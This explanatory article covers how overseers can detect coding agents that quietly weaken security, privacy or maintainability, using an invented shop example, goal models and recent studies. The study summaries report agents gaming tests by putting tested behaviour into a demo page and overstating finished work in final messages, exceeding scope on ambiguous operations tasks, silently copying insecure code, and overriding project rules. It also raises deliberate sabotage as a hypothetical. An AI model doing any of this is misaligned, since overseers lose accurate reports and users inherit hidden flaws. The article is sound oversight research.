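# Detecting silent trade-offs between quality attributes in the decisions of coding agents

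## What a silent trade-off is

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and delivers a finished change. Sometimes the change does exactly what was requested but makes the software worse in another way, for example by making it less secure, less protective of personal data, or harder to modify later. If the agent neither reports this loss nor asks about it, it has made a silent trade-off. The overseer, who may be a person, a team or an automated checker, then decides whether to accept the change without knowing about the loss.

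Agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into a project, which reviewers can comment on and accept or reject. Much of the evidence about a change comes from functional tests, which run the software on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. *Building to the Test* (2026) points out that evaluations of coding agents rely almost entirely on such tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the tests before another writes the code. Each functional test is paired with a separate security test that feeds the program hostile input, because functional tests may never exercise the behaviour that security depends on.

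Static analysis covers some of what tests miss. A static analysis tool inspects code without running it, typically by tracing how data move through the program and searching for dangerous patterns, such as a visitor's text reaching a database command unchecked. Many of these tools label their findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Version 5.0 came out on October 28, 2026 and holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). Each CWE entry describes a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a particular product.

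### Quality attributes, and where privacy fits

Quality attributes, such as security and maintainability, are properties of how well software does its job, as opposed to what it does. The standard list is in ISO/IEC 25010:2023, whose text is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). It divides software product quality into nine characteristics, which it splits into 40 subcharacteristics. The nine are security, maintainability, safety, reliability, flexibility, compatibility, performance efficiency, functional suitability (whether the functions meet users' needs) and interaction capability (whether people can work the product through its interface). Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently a product's maintainers can change it. One of its subcharacteristics is modularity, which limits how far a change to one component affects the others.

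The standard does not rank the nine characteristics, whose priority depends on who uses the system, for what and in what setting. In its table of whom each characteristic affects, maintainability is the only one with no significant influence on the people who use the product for its main purpose. It matters to the people who maintain the code, so a test written from the user's perspective is unlikely to detect a loss of maintainability. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) warns that code can pass tests of the ordinary, error-free case and still fail every systemic criterion in ISO/IEC 25010.

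Privacy is not among the list's nine characteristics or 40 subcharacteristics. The closest entry is confidentiality, a part of security, which means that only authorized people can access the data. The companion standards do not add privacy either. ISO/IEC 25019 covers the effects of a system in use, and the closest headings in a summary by a software architecture site, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, are freedom from various risks and compliance with rules or laws. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft of the standard that supplies measures for the 25010 model, has no privacy heading in its contents. ISO covers privacy in a separate framework, ISO/IEC 29100.

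Good security does not ensure privacy. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022) lists principles from privacy law and finds that they have little or no overlap with information security. These principles include consent, purpose binding (using data only for the purpose that justified collecting them) and data minimisation (holding no more data than that purpose needs). A hospital application described in *On Privacy Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2021) is secure because only people with credentials can open it, but it is not private because any of them can read any patient's records.

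The hospital case can be counted as a failure of confidentiality if we say that the hospital's authorization rules are too loose. That explanation doesn't cover data minimisation, which a system breaches by holding data it doesn't need, even if no unauthorized person ever reads them. An overseer's checklist copied from ISO/IEC 25010 will have no item for that kind of loss, so privacy needs its own item.

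### An invented example: the order-history page

In an invented example, an online shop asks a coding agent to cut the load time of its order history page from 900 milliseconds to under 300. The project's tests log in as a customer, load the page, and confirm that the right orders appear. They also confirm that the page turns away visitors who have not logged in. A timer checks the speed. The agent could meet the request in four ways.

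Option A caches the permission check for an hour. The old page checked on every visit whether the account may see these orders, while the new page checks once and reuses the result for the next 60 minutes. If the shop blocks an account during that time, for example because someone has stolen the password, the thief can keep reading the order history until the hour is up. Every test passes because no test blocks an account within that hour. The checklist in the *Developer Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, includes the rule "Enforce authorization controls on every request". Option A still checks every request, but against permissions that may be up to an hour old. According to OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, authorization faults in general can let both insiders and outsiders view, modify or delete sensitive data.

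Option B copies full customer records into a shared cache, a fast store that several of the shop's other services also read. The page needs only a list of orders, but those services can now read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers too. As in the hospital example, this is a problem even though every service may have valid credentials and the cache may be well secured. The tests don't detect it because they check only the page, which is correct.

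Option C writes database queries directly into the page handler, the code that assembles the page. The shop's design sends all database access through one module, the data-access layer, so that a change to the database requires edits in only one place. With option C, it requires edits in two places, and the second is easy to forget. MITRE's *CWE-1083* covers this weakness and describes it as "primarily a quality issue with no direct security implications". The page looks the same, and the extra work comes with a later change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives a real example of such a delay. A human's code and an agent's code both passed the tests for the original task, but when an agent made a further change to each, only the version built on the human's code passed.

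Option D adds an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find one customer's orders without reading everyone's. It also trims the query to fetch only what the page displays. It doesn't change the permission checks, customer records or code structure. But the index takes up disk space, and saving a new order takes slightly longer because the database has to update the index too.

All four options pass the tests and bring the page under 300 milliseconds, so an overseer who looks only at the results cannot tell them apart.

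### A working definition

"Silent trade-off" is not a standard term, so what follows is a working definition. Let *a* be the agent's change and *r* a reference to compare it with, which can be the previous version of the software or another implementation that meets the stated goal. Let Q_i(x) be the score of version *x* on quality attribute *i*, with higher meaning better, and let t_i be the drop in that attribute that the project will tolerate. The change loses attribute *i* when

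Q_i(r) − Q_i(a) > t_i

One possible security score for the shop is minus the number of minutes a blocked account keeps its access, so higher is better. The old page scores 0 and option A scores −60. If the shop tolerates only five minutes, this drop of 60 is a loss of security. For option D, suppose that saving an order took 40 milliseconds before and takes 42 now. If the shop tolerates five extra milliseconds for saving an order, the slowdown does not count as a loss.

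Each project has to set its own tolerance. The 2026 ISO/IEC draft gives no ranges of values for grading its own measures, on the grounds that these depend on the category of software, the integrity level it needs and what its users want. An hour of leftover access might be acceptable on a recipe site but not in the hospital. The tolerance also has to allow for measurement noise, because any Q_i is in practice an estimate. A page that loads in 290 milliseconds on one run may take 310 on the next.

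*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures quality against a reference, as the definition above requires. It has 16 language models write whole applications from short descriptions and compares each result with the real project the description came from. The security score is (*b* + 1)/(*g* + 1), capped at 1, where *b* and *g* are the numbers of high-risk findings from static analysis in the reference and in the generated code. An application with three such findings scores 1 if the reference also has three, and 0.5 if the reference has one.

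Their benchmark also shows why the definition considers each attribute separately. Pan and colleagues combine five scores into a weighted total, in which security has a weight of 0.24 and efficiency 0.12. For example, an application might take three times as long to run as its reference, which gives it an efficiency score of 1/3, and have one high-risk finding, the same as the reference. If a change makes it as fast as the reference but introduces a second high-risk finding, efficiency rises from 1/3 to 1, which adds 0.08 to the total, and security falls from 1 to 2/3, which subtracts 0.08. The total stays the same, although the application is now faster and less secure. Pan and colleagues publish the five scores next to the total to discourage overreliance on one number, and the separate scores are the ones to use for finding trade-offs. They also warn that static analysis raises false alarms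 and misses real problems, so a change in one score is a reason to investigate but is not conclusive.

#### Forced and unforced losses

A loss is forced if every available option that meets the stated goal has it, and unforced if at least one such option avoids it. Options A, B and C each lose something from the old page that option D keeps, so all three losses are unforced. If the shop had asked for its support staff to be able to read any customer's orders, the loss of privacy would be forced, because every implementation would expose personal data to more people than before. The agent should still mention a forced loss.

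It is easier to prove that a loss was unforced than that it was forced. One counterexample is enough to prove a loss unforced, and finding one can be as simple as writing option D and running the tests. Proving a loss forced means ruling out every alternative, including the ones nobody has thought of, so "there was no other way" is a weak excuse until somebody has looked for another way. If the reference *r* is another option that meets the goal, any loss against *r* is unforced by definition, since choosing *r* would have avoided it. Whether a loss was forced is an open question only when the comparison is with the previous version.

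When several attributes are involved, an agent may be able to avoid any particular loss but not all of them. If option D is removed from the example, option A's loss of security is still avoidable, because B and C leave the permission check alone, and the losses from B and C are avoidable in the same way. But every remaining option loses something, so the shop faces a real conflict of the kind that software architects locate at trade-off points. The agent has no basis for settling it unless someone has recorded what the shop values, for example in a goal model, which is a graph of goals and the options that help or hurt them. Picking one of the three options without mentioning the conflict is the clearest case of a silent trade-off.

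The same pattern occurs in real projects. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of a bug in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, that returned duplicate results from databases. An early patch added a simple call to the function distinct(). It passed all the tests, and the project quickly accepted it. Developers later reverted it because distinct() did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django sites run on. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared distinct() with dict.fromkeys() and Exists() and chose Exists(). When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to a recent coding agent, Live-SWE-agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it also chose distinct(), an unforced loss compared with Exists(), and passed every test in the benchmark.

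#### When a loss is silent

A loss is silent if the agent does not state, in its report, its questions or its records, that a quality attribute got weaker and why. Naming the technique is not enough. "Added caching to speed up the order history" is true of option A but leaves out the effect on blocked accounts. "Permission results now last an hour, so a blocked account can keep reading its orders for up to an hour" is a disclosure. With that sentence in the pull request, option A becomes an open compromise without any change to the code, and the shop can accept it, refuse it or shorten the hour to five minutes.

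### What a silent trade-off is not

An ordinary bug is a failure in what the software does. For example, a page shows the wrong orders, or crashes for a customer who has none. A better functional test would catch it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in successive releases of an agent's harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. The project had more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests. Releases passed their functional tests, but the agent still became less effective or less efficient. The study classes these declines as quality regressions "rather than functional defects".

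A silent trade-off also presupposes that the agent reached the goal, so failing to deliver what the request asked for does not count as one, even when the tests pass. *Building to the Test* describes agents that had access to the tests and passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, while leaving the library the request was about unused or unwritten.

A weakness that was already in the code is not a loss either. If the old order-history page had a security hole and the agent left it alone, the agent's change did not make the page less secure. A helpful agent might point out the hole, but leaving it in place is not trading security for speed. This is one reason to use the previous version as the reference. Compared with an alternative that closed the hole, the agent's change would look like a loss of security.

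An insecure result alone therefore does not show that the agent made a trade-off, because in a trade-off the decision that causes the loss also serves the goal. A scan of the finished code finds weaknesses but does not show when they were introduced or what benefit came with them. Some will predate the agent's changes. Others are plain omissions. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* reports that AI-generated code often gets the local function right but leaves out things such as structured logging, concurrency control and monitoring unless someone demands them, and leaving out monitoring does not make a page faster. An agent can also give up functionality for security, since *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* notes that security-focused code generation can remove logic that the task requires.

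An overseer can test whether a loss in one attribute produced a gain in another by undoing that one decision and measuring again. In this case, the overseer would put the permission check back on every request. If the page returns to 900 milliseconds, the weaker security was making it faster. If the page stays fast, the cached check added no speed, and the shop can restore the protection without slowing the page. Option C might well turn out this way. MITRE's *CWE-1057*, a close relative of CWE-1083 in version 4.19.1 of the catalogue, states that going around the central data component can make a product slower, because developers may have tuned that component for speed. Option C would then have saved the agent some work without saving the customer any time.

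Deliberate sabotage is the hardest related problem to tell apart from a silent trade-off, because the code can be the same. An agent that wanted to help a thief stay logged in could write option A, and so could an agent that wanted a fast page and never thought about blocked accounts. Detection does not have to decide between them, since the customer with the stolen password is exposed for the same hour in both cases. It needs the change, a reference, a measurement and the agent's report, all of which an overseer can get. The agent's intent is much harder to establish.

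In the Django case, a human first proposed distinct(), and the agent later made the same choice. We can see that the patch failed on PostgreSQL without knowing that person's motives. Agents break a project's design rules partly because they don't know them. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the rules relevant to each issue, the violation rate fell by up to 6.35 percentage points but stayed above 30%, so ignorance doesn't explain all the violations.

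Intent does matter in one respect, because it affects which attributes get worse. An honest agent causes losses through lapses in attention, so some of them will be in attributes the overseer measures. An agent that meant harm and knew which attributes those were would confine its losses to the others.

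## Why coding agents give up quality attributes without saying so

The agent in the order-history example could have arrived at option A, the hour-long permission cache, in several ways. Nobody told it how to speed up the page, so it may have used the first technique it came up with. It may have optimised for the timer and the tests, none of which involve a blocked account. It may have copied another page in the shop that already cached its permission checks. Or it may have noticed that speed conflicted with security and chosen speed. The code would be the same in all these cases, but each cause tends to leave different traces, which an overseer can use to decide where to look.

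### Choices nobody asked about

Most requests leave most of the design open, and the agent fills in the rest. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents make architectural decisions (decisions about a system's main parts and how they fit together) without anyone having asked for them:

1. Model selection. Different language models write differently structured code, so picking another model from a menu can change the design.
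2. Task decomposition. An agent that gives each file to a separate sub-agent is also drawing the boundaries between modules.
3. Default configuration. A project can give agents rules in an instruction file, but if nobody has written one, the agent falls back on what was common in its training data.
4. Scaffolding and autonomous generation. A template comes with a framework, a database and a login system. An agent that builds a whole project from one prompt makes all those choices at once.
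5. Integration protocols. The tool determines whether the new software reaches outside services through a common standard or through connections that tie it to one platform.

Konrad and colleagues call the result "vibe architecting", after "vibe coding", the practice of building software by describing it in plain language. The agent makes the decisions together, within seconds, and without the written reasons that a team of architects might have kept.

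To illustrate the point, they had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from an FAQ | 141 | 2 | FAQ loader, chat handler |
| Replies as structured data in a checked format | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retry and fallback code |
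| An agent that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and call in a human | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, database |

Konrad and colleagues say that this is an illustration, not a proof. They ran each prompt once, with one tool and one model, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs of the same prompt. The prompts also ask for different things. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that answers from an FAQ, and they concede that their wording already implied some of the architecture. The database is more telling, because the third prompt lists three tools and no storage. The finished program still keeps its state in a database, which is one more place where customers' data could end up.

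*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) counts unrequested choices in smaller programs. Wu defines an implicit assumption as something that the prompt doesn't state, that the code treats as true, and that has an alternative which would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. In one example, the prompt asks for a login system, and the generated code passes every functional test but protects the stored passwords with MD5, a hash function far too weak for that purpose. Wu's benchmark of 180 ambiguous tasks contains 676 implicit assumptions, between two and five per task. Only 3% of the tasks involve an assumption about security, partly because few of them touch on security. Many of the other assumptions concern things like whether a function returns an empty list or an error, so unrequested choices are common but usually don't sacrifice a quality attribute.

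Different agents can also make the same choices. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four agents, two running on Anthropic's models and two on OpenAI's, to add a feature to a small web application from which they had removed all comparable code. They looked at six design choices with two workable answers each, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text. For each choice the four agents favoured the same answer, and they picked it in 359 of 360 runs. It was always the most direct way to get the required behaviour. None of the six choices was about security, but the result suggests that comparing a change with a second agent's attempt at the same request may not reveal an unrequested choice, because both may contain it.

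An agent that is unsure what the user wants could ask, but agents often guess instead. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using operations tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction identified the action and its target, and let the agents run commands without human approval. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. This is only indirect evidence about trade-offs between quality attributes, because deleting the wrong branch is not a loss of a quality attribute.

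Comparing the change with the request reveals unrequested choices, such as a new dependency, data store or outside connection. Omissions are harder to see. The login code in Wu's example also issues session tokens with no expiry date, and nothing in the code shows that one is missing.

### Working to the visible check

Agents also adapt their work to whatever check they can run. *Building to the Test* shows this by varying the agent's access to the tests. The agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table from React as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. A suite of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's.

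Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions. Under c0, the agent had no access to the tests. Under c3, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Its instructions described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal". Under c9, the agent had the same access, but its instructions left out that warning and were looser in general.

Without access, the agents wrote real libraries but left them unfinished, and the libraries passed between 148 and 189 of the tests. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code in isolation and so missed much of what happens when a user clicks, drags or presses keys. In one run, the agent considered testing in a real browser but decided against it.

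With access to the test suite, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library scored 161. But the tests need a demo page that displays the table, and in seven of the runs the agent had written some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. The researchers audited four table functions, such as sorting and column resizing, in each of the twelve runs. In 12 of these 48 cases, the library had its own version of the function, but the demo never called it. In another 8, the library had no working version.

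The researchers disabled the uncalled code and reran the tests to confirm that it did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same edit made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run whose demo did depend on the library.

The runs that delivered a working library come closer to a silent trade-off. In four of them, Claude's demo used the library for all four functions and passed every test. But those four libraries had neither tests written by Claude nor the file Angular needs to publish a library as a package. All three libraries that Claude wrote without access to the test suite had both. The missing file partly reflects a different choice of build tool, but the missing tests clearly leave the next maintainer worse off.

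*SpecBench* (2026) measures a related gap on long tasks, which is the pass rate on tests the agent can see minus the pass rate on hidden tests. The visible tests check individual features, while the hidden tests combine those features as a user would. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, so a perfect score on them is very weak evidence about anything they don't test.

An overseer can look for work that is excellent where checks cover it and poor elsewhere. They can withhold some checks from the agent, or disable part of the delivered code to see whether any test fails. They can also read the agent's logs and final message. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another, the final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts of the table, although the agent had delivered a single 1,758-line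 file instead of a library.

It is still unclear how common this is. The experiment covers one task and one product, and it didn't measure security or privacy. Even so, the result should worry teams that measure speed but rely on reviewers to judge security.

### Copying what is already there

In an existing project, the surrounding code can outweigh an agent's own habits. Zhu and colleagues restored the comparable code in their web application, writing all of it in the way the agents did not favour, and told the agents to follow the project's conventions. The agents did so in 359 of 360 runs. This is normally good for maintainability, since consistent code is easier to work on, but it is less good when the existing code is insecure.

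In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code. In 96 of the tasks, the agent wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished applications that it didn't need and the prompt didn't mention. Three models were tested in this part of the study: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Compared with having no other applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

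The gap was much wider in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to read the surrounding code to do its job. The researchers took 20 places where a project had once had a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They removed the code there and asked the agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had or lacked the check that prevents the flaw. In one task from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar function in a neighbouring file. It included the check when that function had one and left it out otherwise.

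Across all 20 places, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that built and withstood a known attack fell from 91% with secure surroundings to 42% with insecure ones. The other four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse. The drops ranged from 25 to 49 points and averaged 35.4. None of these losses was forced, because the researchers had made sure that each project contained what the agent needed to write the code securely.

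Nearby code seems to influence agents most. When Zhu and colleagues made the code for the feature being extended contradict the code for a parallel feature, the agents followed the parallel feature in only 13 of 1,079 runs. This is consistent with Sun's web tasks, where the neighbouring applications had little effect.

Instructions changed the size of the effect without removing it. Telling the agents to follow the project's code style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them of good security practice, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web tasks, agents given the warning gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. They seem to have copied less from secure and insecure code alike, instead of distinguishing between the two.

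Sun and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. Yet when asked to review the code they had just written, three of the five models found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar, equally flawed code in 76.5% of cases. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but here the experiment supports these explanations. The reviews don't show that the agents were hiding anything, since an agent may find a bug when asked about bugs without having considered it earlier.

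When an agent copies a flaw, the original is still elsewhere in the project. An overseer who suspects a change contains a copied flaw can search for the original as Sun and colleagues searched for similar code, by using approximate text matching and then reading the candidates. The flaw counts against the change even though the pattern is old, because the project now has it in one more place. It is worth fixing the original as well, since the next agent may otherwise copy it again.

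### Conflict between values

So far the agent has had no instruction to favour one quality attribute over another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested what happens when it has one. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with three small language models: GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each project had an instruction file with a rule that favoured one value over another. There were three pairs of values:

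- Utility against privacy: whether to send user records to an analytics system raw or anonymised.
- Convenience against security: whether to write the passwords of test accounts into the source code.
- Efficiency against security: whether to rely on a stored login check or check again before each sensitive payment operation. This is close to the choice behind option A.

Each pair of values was tested under four conditions. The rule favoured one value or the other, and the files either contained comments against the rule or did not. These comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a violation. Each model completed ten runs under each condition, with 12 requests per run in random order. After each request, a program searched the new code for a pattern that showed whether the agent had followed the rule. A second language model judged whether any violation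 looked intentional.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly protected security and privacy, contrary to the popular view that agents always sacrifice security for convenience. When the rule required raw user records and the comments were in favour of privacy, both models often anonymised the records anyway. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule without the comments, but almost always did with them. Both models also increasingly refused to write passwords into the code as a run went on. When the rule required the stored login check, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by step 9, while Haiku 4.5 hardly broke it at all. When the rules were reversed to protect privacy or security, both models rarely broke them, even when the comments were in favour of doing so.

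Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently. Its clearest violations came when the rule required anonymised records and the comments complained about lost accuracy. It then favoured utility over privacy by sending raw records, but the trade-off was not silent because it told the user it was sending them "without anonymization".

The direction of a loss depends on the model and the situation, so an overseer should watch for both. An agent that anonymises records against instructions can make the data useless to the system that needs them while every other test passes. Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values that the models hold strongly. Their comparison supports this only if the comments on both sides were equally persuasive, and a threat of legal fines may be more persuasive than a complaint about accuracy. An agent might also reasonably take a notice from the auditors as a newer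 instruction that replaces the rule.

These results are in some tension with Sun's, in which much stronger models copied insecure code. A plausible explanation is that the files in Saebo's experiment explicitly mentioned security and privacy, while the prompts in Sun's basic condition didn't. If so, models protect security when something draws attention to it and otherwise overlook it. Consistent with this, Sun's agents wrote more secure code when reminded to follow good security practice. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

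This kind of conflict is the easiest of the four causes to trace if the project has written down its rule. The overseer can compare the code with the rule, often with a simple text search, and look for comments near the change with arguments against the rule. Checking only the first few changes isn't enough, because violations tended to increase over a run.

### What experiments have shown

The evidence for copying is the strongest. Sun and colleagues held the task constant, changed the surrounding code, and saw the same direction of effect in every model they tested. *Building to the Test* also changed the suspected cause directly, but its 18 runs of one task show only that the effect exists and can't establish how common it is. Nor does it establish whether the habit comes from training that rewards passing tests. Saebo's experiment shows that comments in a codebase can push an agent into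 breaking a rule. Strongly held values may be the reason, but that is an interpretation, and the study did little causal analysis to support it. The study also used small models from 2025 and rather artificial either-or choices.

The case for unrequested choices rests more on argument. Konrad's five mechanisms come from a survey of tools, and no experiment has measured how much each one reduces quality. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) likewise argues, without testing it, that going straight from a prompt to running code skips design decisions on which security and maintainability depend. But experiments do support one part of the argument, that what a request leaves out makes a difference. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that agents wrote more secure code on two benchmarks when given the security requirements that a task left unstated,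 with no change to the model. Zhu and colleagues added a written rule about response format to four open-source projects whose existing code contradicted it. The number of runs that worked and followed the rule rose from 0 to 117 of 120.

None of these studies measures how often each cause contributes in ordinary projects, and a single change can have several causes. An overseer who needs to know why a particular loss happened can add the missing requirement, hide the tests or repair the similar code, as in these studies, and then give the agent the same request again. Each version needs several runs because the same agent can write different code each time.

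## Writing down the goals that a request leaves out

The shop in the invented example asked for a faster page, but nobody wrote down that a blocked account should lose access at once. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should do and why, has methods for finding such unstated requirements. Goal-oriented methods look for the goals behind a request and draw them as a graph, called a goal model. An overseer can then compare a change with the whole graph, not just with the request.

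### From a request to its goals

A goal is an objective that a system should achieve. The computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde observes in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that most goals are implicit, so somebody has to identify them. Asking why something already written down is needed leads to the broader goal behind it, and asking how to achieve that goal shows what it requires.

The method can reveal requirements that the original document left out. In a case study of train control in the San Francisco Bay Area, one goal was that trains should never enter a closed gate. Asking why led to the broader goal of keeping trains off switches set in the wrong position. Meeting that goal also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, a requirement that was found only through the analysis.

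The shop's page should load quickly to keep customers happy. That also requires hiding their orders from strangers and their personal data from services that don't need it. All database access goes through one module to keep the shop easy to change, but this goal, maintainability, comes up only when someone asks why the module is used.

Goal models connect goals by refinement:

- An AND-refinement splits a goal into subgoals that together are enough to achieve it. "Only current customers see their orders" splits into three: the page turns away visitors who haven't logged in, each account sees only its own orders, and a blocked account loses access at once. The shop's tests cover the first two.
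- An OR-refinement lists alternatives, any one of which is enough. Options A to D are alternatives for "the page loads in under 300 milliseconds".

Refinement in this strict sense doesn't suit a goal like "customers are happy to use the shop", which has no sharp test of success. John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon called such goals softgoals in their 1992 NFR framework. NFR stands for non-functional requirements, another term for requirements about quality. A design satisfices a softgoal if it achieves the goal within acceptable limits. *Using Non-Functional Requirements to Systematically Support Change* (Chung, Nixon and Yu, 1995) applies the framework to changes to software, with confidentiality and performance among the goals.

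A goal about a quality attribute is not always soft. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* gives the example of never disclosing sensitive information, which a system either does or doesn't achieve. Rewriting the soft goal "keep customer data private" as "each service can read only the customer data it needs" makes it much more precise and lets an overseer check it against a list of services and their permissions.

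Contribution links show how goals and options affect other goals. There are four basic types, often written ++, +, − and −−:

- Make (++): achieving one goal is enough to achieve the other.
- Help (+): it counts towards the other goal but doesn't guarantee it.
- Hurt (−): it counts against the other goal.
- Break (−−): it is enough to defeat the other goal.

*Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) illustrates these links with a fictitious model of a car manufacturer's strategy, in which better cars help customer loyalty and higher prices hurt it.

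Operationalisation turns the goals at the bottom of the graph into something programmers can build. In the NFR framework, this means choosing a technique, such as an index or a cache. Another method, KAOS, turns a goal into conditions on the system's operations. For example, van Lamsweerde starts with the goal "doors stay closed while the train is moving" and derives the condition that the operation Move may start only when the doors are closed. The equivalent condition for the shop is that the operation "show the order history" may run only if the account isn't blocked.

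It also matters whose goals they are. Eric Yu's i* framework maps how people, organisations and systems depend on one another to achieve a goal, perform a task or provide a resource. The shop depends on the coding agent for a faster page, customers depend on the shop to protect their data, and the maintainers depend on whoever edits the code to respect its structure. The person who wrote the request may be neither a customer nor a maintainer, which is one reason the request can leave out those groups' goals.

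### The goal graph of the order-history page

The graph for the example has two softgoals at the top, "customers are happy to use the shop" and "the shop is easy to change". Five goals support them.

| Goal | Softgoal it helps | Effect of the options |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads in under 300 milliseconds | Happy customers | Any of the four achieves it |
| Only current customers see their orders | Happy customers | A breaks the subgoal about blocked accounts |
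| Each service can read only the customer data it needs | Happy customers | B breaks it |
| Saving an order is quick | Happy customers | D hurts it |
| All database access goes through one module | Easy to change | C breaks it |

Only the first goal was in the request. Somebody has to work out the effects in the last column by reading each option. The graph doesn't identify those effects, but it prompts a question about every goal, such as "does this change let a blocked account keep its access?"

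### Passing labels up the graph

Once the links are in place, an overseer can work out how each option affects the goals higher up. The NFR framework does this with four main labels. A goal is satisficed (S) if there is a case that the option achieves it and none that it doesn't, denied (D) if the reverse holds, conflicting (C) if there is a case on both sides, and undetermined (U) if there is none on either. The procedure, as van Lamsweerde sets it out, works from the bottom up:

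1. Label the lowest goals according to the option's effect on them.
2. Follow each link to the goal above. Through a help link, a denied goal passes on D, but a satisficed goal passes on only U+, meaning inconclusive positive support. A hurt link turns S into D and D into U+. If every subgoal in an AND-refinement is S, the goal above is S too.
3. Ask a person to turn the inconclusive labels into definite ones.
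4. Merge the labels that each goal has collected by keeping the lowest, where S and D rank highest, U comes next and C is lowest.
5. Repeat until the top goals have labels.

Under option A, the subgoal about blocked accounts is D, so "only current customers see their orders" is also D. "Customers are happy to use the shop" therefore receives one D, and a U+ from each of the other three goals that help it. If the person in step 3 decides that this support remains undetermined, the merged label is U, and the top of the graph no longer shows the denial.

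van Lamsweerde runs into the same problem with software that schedules meetings. Asking participants for their free dates by email ends up with the labels U, U and U, and reading their electronic calendars with D, U and U. Both merge into U, although only the second option has a denial. For an overseer this is a serious flaw, so it is better to keep the separate labels.

Giorgini and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the evidence for and against each goal separately. Each kind of evidence can be full (F), partial (P) or none (N), in that order of strength. Let Sat(*G*) be the evidence that goal *G* is satisfied and Den(*G*) the evidence that it is denied. The rules for passing evidence to *G* are:

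- From subgoals in an AND-refinement: Sat(*G*) is the lowest of their Sat values, and Den(*G*) is the highest of their Den values. For an OR-refinement, swap "lowest" and "highest".
- From a goal *H* that helps *G*: Sat(*G*) = min(Sat(*H*), P) and Den(*G*) = min(Den(*H*), P), so full evidence becomes partial.
- From a goal *H* that hurts *G*: Den(*G*) = min(Sat(*H*), P) and Sat(*G*) = min(Den(*H*), P), so evidence changes sides.
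- Make and break links work like help and hurt links, but without the limit of P.

A goal with several incoming links keeps the highest value of each kind. The algorithm recalculates every goal until nothing changes, which takes at most 6*n* + 1 rounds for *n* goals and usually only a few. Values never go down, so a benefit can't cancel a loss. If a goal has evidence on both sides, the conflict stays visible, and Giorgini and colleagues call it strong if the evidence is full on both sides and weak otherwise.

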